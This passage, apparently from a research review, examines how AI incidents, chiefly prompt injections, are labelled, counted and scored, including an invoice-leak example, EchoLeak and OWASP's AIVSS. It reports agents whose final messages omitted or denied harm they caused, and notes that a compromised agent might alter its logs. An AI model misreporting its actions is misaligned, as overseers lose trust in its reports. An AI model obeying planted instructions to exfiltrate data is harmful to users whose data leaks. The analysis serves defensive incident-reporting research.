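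The best defence of the broad frameworks is that they were never meant for counting incidents. A hospital that buys an email assistant needs to decide who is responsible for it, what it may access and when to switch it off, and those decisions do not depend on whether a leak is classed as prompt injection or data privacy. Overlapping categories can even help, because an event that is both a security and a privacy problem should reach both the security team and the privacy officer. Vassilev and colleagues describe their terminology as a starting point, not an exhaustive list.

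*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) supports this defence by dividing governance among laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. NIST's framework is placed among the standards, so expecting it to supply measurements too would be unreasonable. But Agarwal and Nene also find that neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework gives organisations the detailed procedures they need to apply the rules consistently. Incident reporting was especially undeveloped when they wrote, and most jurisdictions had no standard categories for it.

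The defence is less convincing when an organisation uses a framework to set priorities. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A company deciding whether to spend money on addressing prompt injection or false answers therefore needs some estimate of how often each occurs. NIST acknowledges that such estimates are difficult and that the science of measuring AI risks is immature. It says organisations can treat some risks as likely, particularly those demonstrated in similar circumstances.

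That advice is risky for prompt injection, which has been demonstrated far more often than it is known to have caused harm. A company can get better evidence by recording the injections that reach its own assistant, including blocked ones, although no regulator asks for that number.

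## Labelling studies and proposed record formats

To count prompt injections, a person or a model has to read each report and decide whether it describes one. In the one study that measured the accuracy of these decisions, labels of "prompt injection" were usually right. Rules that allow only one cause per event affect the count more than wrong labels do, because most successful attacks also depend on something the developer did. Records with several fields would avoid many of these problems, but public reports often lack the information to fill them in.

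### How often labels are right

Three language models labelled the records that Lambros and Wilson used to test OWASP's ranking. The models were right about 93% of the records they labelled as prompt injection, but only 31% of those they labelled as hidden context exposure, which means revealing system prompts and similar material. Some of the other 69% were probably prompt injections, because the models struggled to tell the two apart and many real attacks involve both, such as when an attacker exposes a system prompt to write a better injection.

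One reviewer supplied the correct answers for 1,200 records. Before seeing the models' votes, the reviewer disagreed with their consensus on 75% of the records. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the models on only 553 (46%), so the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer at least about 350 times. The reviewer may have noticed something they had missed, or may have deferred to the models. Nobody can tell which without a second reviewer. Some of the disagreement was about whether a record belonged on the list, since about 38% of the 1,200 fitted none of the categories.

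Lambros and Wilson also classified 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. Most of the assignments did not match, although they call the result modest corroboration. They do not break it down by category, so agreement on prompt injection may have been higher or lower than on the rest.

Wang and colleagues had two models from different companies label each incident independently. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

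**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.65 on whether an agent's decision caused the harm to 0.88 on the type of adversary. This is fairly good, but each incident had six labels, and the models disagreed on at least one of them in 134 of the 253 incidents. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, settled these disagreements, except in 22 cases where all three models chose different values for a label and one of the researchers decided.

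GPT-5.6-luna later relabelled the 72 incidents that had caused harm in the wild, without seeing the earlier labels. Its labels matched the earlier ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents (92%). Kappa was only 0.68, because most of these incidents had no attacker and two labellers would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. The root cause matched in 55 incidents and differed in 17. Only two of the 72 are labelled as prompt injection, so a few errors could change that count severalfold. One of the researchers also checked 30 random incidents from the catalogue and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

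### One leak with three necessary causes

Suppose an email assistant leaked a company's invoices after a stranger's message instructed it to collect them. The assistant had access to the finance folder, although it needed only the inbox. Its window also loaded images from any web address, which let the data out. If any one of these three conditions had been absent, the invoices would have stayed in the company.

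Now suppose a catalogue has 100 events: 30 leaks like this one, ten injections with no other cause, such as a planted sentence that falsifies a summary, and 60 accidents with one cause each. Prompt injection's share depends on the counting rule:

| Rule | Label for the invoice leak | Prompt injection's share of the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Cause closest to the agent's decision | Prompt injection | 40% |
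| Flaw that the developer could repair most easily | Open outward channel | 10% |
| Consequence | Information disclosure | 0% |
| Equal split among necessary causes | One-third prompt injection | 20% |
| All necessary causes, as a share of events | Three labels | 40% |
| All necessary causes, as a share of labels | Three labels | 25% |

Wang and colleagues use the first rule. Their guide also tells labellers to choose "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fits, so an event with both planted text and excessive permissions should always count as an injection. This rule suits their experiments, which remove the planted text and check whether the harm stops. It is less useful to a company deciding what to fix, which can restrict an assistant's permissions but can't stop strangers from writing emails.

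A different rule for choosing the root cause could more than halve prompt injection's 41% share of the 199 catalogued incidents. Researchers demonstrated 44 injections that disclosed data, each of which required some route for the data to reach the attacker. If the labellers had named that route as the root cause, at most 38 incidents, or 19%, would still count as prompt injection.

Wang and colleagues also found that many harmful actions have more than one cause. They took 208 test sessions in which an agent had done harm and returned to the moment before the first harmful step. They changed one thing, such as deleting the attacker's text or adding a warning, and had the same model choose again five times. They counted a change as identifying a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

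At least one cause was identified in 118 sessions, and several in 62 of those. An attacker's text was a cause in 13 of the 118 sessions (11%) but made up only 13 of the 207 causes identified in them (6%). These percentages apply only to the test sessions, but they show that counting events and counting causes can give different results outside invented examples too.

The Agent Incident Registry allows several labels per event. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 codes from OWASP's list for agents to 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records have more than one code. The invoice leak would be coded as goal hijack, because an attacker's text redirected the agent, and probably also as tool misuse. The list has no code for the open outward channel.

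Giving a record several codes avoids having to pick one cause, but the shares then add up to more than 100%. A code that appeared on 200 of the registry's records would cover 44% of the records and make up 21% of the codes, so anyone quoting a share has to say which total it refers to. The coding is also hard to check. Automatic rules alone produced the codes for 175 records. A second person reviewed every record and its existing labels but could see the first person's decisions, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic.

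### Separate fields for separate facts

The registry also has fields that each describe a different aspect of an event. Four of them matter most for counting prompt injections:

- **Who acted:** the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or someone only got it to produce a response.
- **How the event surfaced:** through an attack or attempt in the wild, a failure without an attacker, a disclosure to the vendor or a research demonstration.
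- **Entry route:** one of eight families, including direct injection, indirect injection and malicious components.
- **Realized harm:** whether a real party suffered a consequence.

These fields let readers select only harmful indirect injections, or every demonstrated injection, from the same catalogue. Kumar and colleagues also mark 113 records in which it is debatable who acted, so readers can calculate how much the doubt matters. Among records where the agent acted, the share with realized harm is 33%, or 32% without the debatable ones. Even if the debatable labels were wrong in whatever way moved the share most, it would stay between 27% and 42%.

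Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts, who proposed more technical detail. Their September 2026 list of report elements includes message histories, the model's written reasoning, everything the agent read or changed, and the origin of any outside data. It has separate entries for the tools available to the agent and the tools it called, with the exact inputs and responses for each call. It also has separate entries for the agent's autonomy as designed and its autonomy at the time of the incident. Other elements cover the agent's identity, the chain of people or agents that delegated the task, and communication between agents.

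For the invoice leak, such a report would show the stranger's message, the assistant's access to the finance folder and the request that opened it. The delegation chain would help with cases like the cryptocurrency transfer relayed by Grok, where it was unclear whose instruction the payment bot had followed. But the list has no element for harm or for how the event was discovered, so it could supplement the registry's fields but not replace them. It is also a first draft. Pustozerova and colleagues have not decided which elements should be mandatory, and they report no test of the format on real incidents.

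Classifying an event by attack stage, as Brodt and colleagues do, would also keep the injection separate from the theft that follows it. This works well when researchers publish every step of an attack, but when a company discovers only the theft, whoever records the event has to guess the earlier stages. Stages also don't show whether the attack had a victim, so a catalogue would still need a field for harm.

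### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP has proposed an AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS, that adjusts a CVSS score for what an agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. The scorer rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, including the agent's autonomy, its tools, its memory between sessions and the unpredictability of its behaviour. OWASP then combines them with the CVSS score:

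**uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier**

**AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor**

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is neither. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

A demonstrated flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 gets an AIVSS score of 8.5 in an agent whose factors add up to 5, because the uplift is 3 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 1.46. In a simpler application whose factors add up to 1, the same flaw scores 7.3. AIVSS therefore partly solves the problem that one CVSS score can't describe the same flaw in different deployments. OWASP sensibly concludes that if most of a score comes from the uplift, restricting the agent will help more than patching the flaw.

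Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which lowers it from 8.5 to 5.7. This is below the original CVSS score, even though OWASP calls that score the "baseline risk floor". OWASP requires evidence before a scorer may credit safeguards, but it describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and says it still needs calibration against real deployments.

AIVSS does little to identify prompt injection. Two of OWASP's worked examples begin with an injected message, but one illustrates tool misuse and the other cascading failures. The scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In the first eight examples, CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4 become AIVSS scores from 8.9 to 10.0, seven of them critical. These examples assume no effective safeguards and fairly capable agents, so real scores may vary more.

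The system also scores demonstrated and real attacks almost the same, with threat multipliers of 0.97 and 1. OWASP justifies this by arguing that injections need no programming and that AI can quickly turn a demonstration into a usable attack. That may be reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix a flaw, but a reader can't tell from the score whether anyone was harmed.

Scores from different versions are not comparable. *Beyond the Mandate*, an August 2026 security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, still used version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the sum of the factors. For the flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 and factors adding up to 5, version 0.5 gives 6.0 before further adjustments, while version 0.8 gives 8.5. If a database stored only the final number, the flaw would look less serious when scored with the older version.

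### EchoLeak in one record

A record for EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, could combine the proposals as follows:

| Field | Taken from | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Registry | The agent: data could leave without any further human choice |
| How it surfaced | Registry | Disclosure to the vendor |
| Entry route | Registry | Indirect prompt injection, by email |
| Realized harm | Registry | None documented |
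| Autonomy at the time | Registry and expert list | Assistant, in a session the employee had started |
| Data read | Expert list | The attacker's email and whatever else Copilot retrieved |
| Permissions | Expert list | Access to the employee's mail, files and chats |
| Outward channel | Neither | An image address, passed on by an approved Teams service |
| Attack stages | Brodt and colleagues | Four of seven, from initial access to data theft |
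| Message histories and logs | Expert list | Not public |

Kumar and colleagues published the assessments of harm and autonomy. The other registry entries follow from their coding rules, and the remaining details come from public accounts of the attack.

This record would settle several disagreements about EchoLeak. Its disclosure and harm fields show that the "real-world" exploit had no documented victim, and its autonomy field qualifies the term "zero-click". Because the entry route and the outward channel have separate fields, nobody has to choose between Microsoft's name for the flaw and the researchers'. Catalogues that define an incident differently could also use the same records to calculate their own totals.

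The record would not settle the severity score, because listing Copilot's permissions doesn't show where the disputed security boundary lies. AIVSS would not settle it either, because it requires a CVSS 4.0 score and both official scores use version 3.1. The harm entry also relies mainly on Microsoft's account. The registry's own field would list it as "false", which readers could mistake for evidence that nobody was harmed. "None documented" is more accurate for an attack designed to go unnoticed.

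### Fields that sources cannot fill

Public sources leave many of these fields empty. In the registry, 390 of the 487 records have no information on whether safeguards worked, and the field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487. Kumar and colleagues also found too little information to analyse how much authority an agent had or whether its actions were reversible.

These gaps can affect which cause a labeller chooses. In the invoice leak, a public report would probably mention the planted text, because that is the unusual part of the story. If the report left out the assistant's access to the finance folder, even a careful labeller could not list excessive permissions as a cause. A field for permissions would at least show that this information was missing.

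Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they rebuilt incidents, because 11 of their replications needed a product detail that the report had omitted. Reports also seldom gave the model's version, the system prompt or the conversation before the harmful action. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for a complete report. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49.

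The company running the agent could fill in far more if it had saved the evidence. Planted text may be in the model's input only briefly, so Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the full input in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. Otherwise a compromised agent might change its own logs. But they don't know how much activity before and after an incident a company needs to keep. Complete logs are also expensive to store and may conflict with the duty to collect no more personal data than necessary.

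### Reports that leak data

A detailed report can expose secrets. The message history of an email assistant may contain much of a mailbox, and the experts' list includes the authentication tokens an agent used, which could give a reader access to other systems if the tokens are still valid. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company that has to report incidents just to get its confidential information into the report. If another AI agent files or analyses the reports, an attacker could also try to manipulate that agent, and an injection quoted in a report is an obvious way to do so.

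They therefore distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses, and suggest different levels of detail for the public, for researchers reproducing an incident and for courts. For standardised reports, they recommend fixed categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to contain several reports. This would protect victims but make mistakes harder to correct. If a company classified a prompt injection as data disclosure, an outside researcher would have no description to recognise it by.

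Broad categories could also hide the number of harmful prompt injections. Wang and colleagues' catalogue contains two, so a public database that withheld categories with fewer than, say, five reports would omit them. If the database merged them with other attacks to reach five, readers could no longer tell how many were prompt injections.
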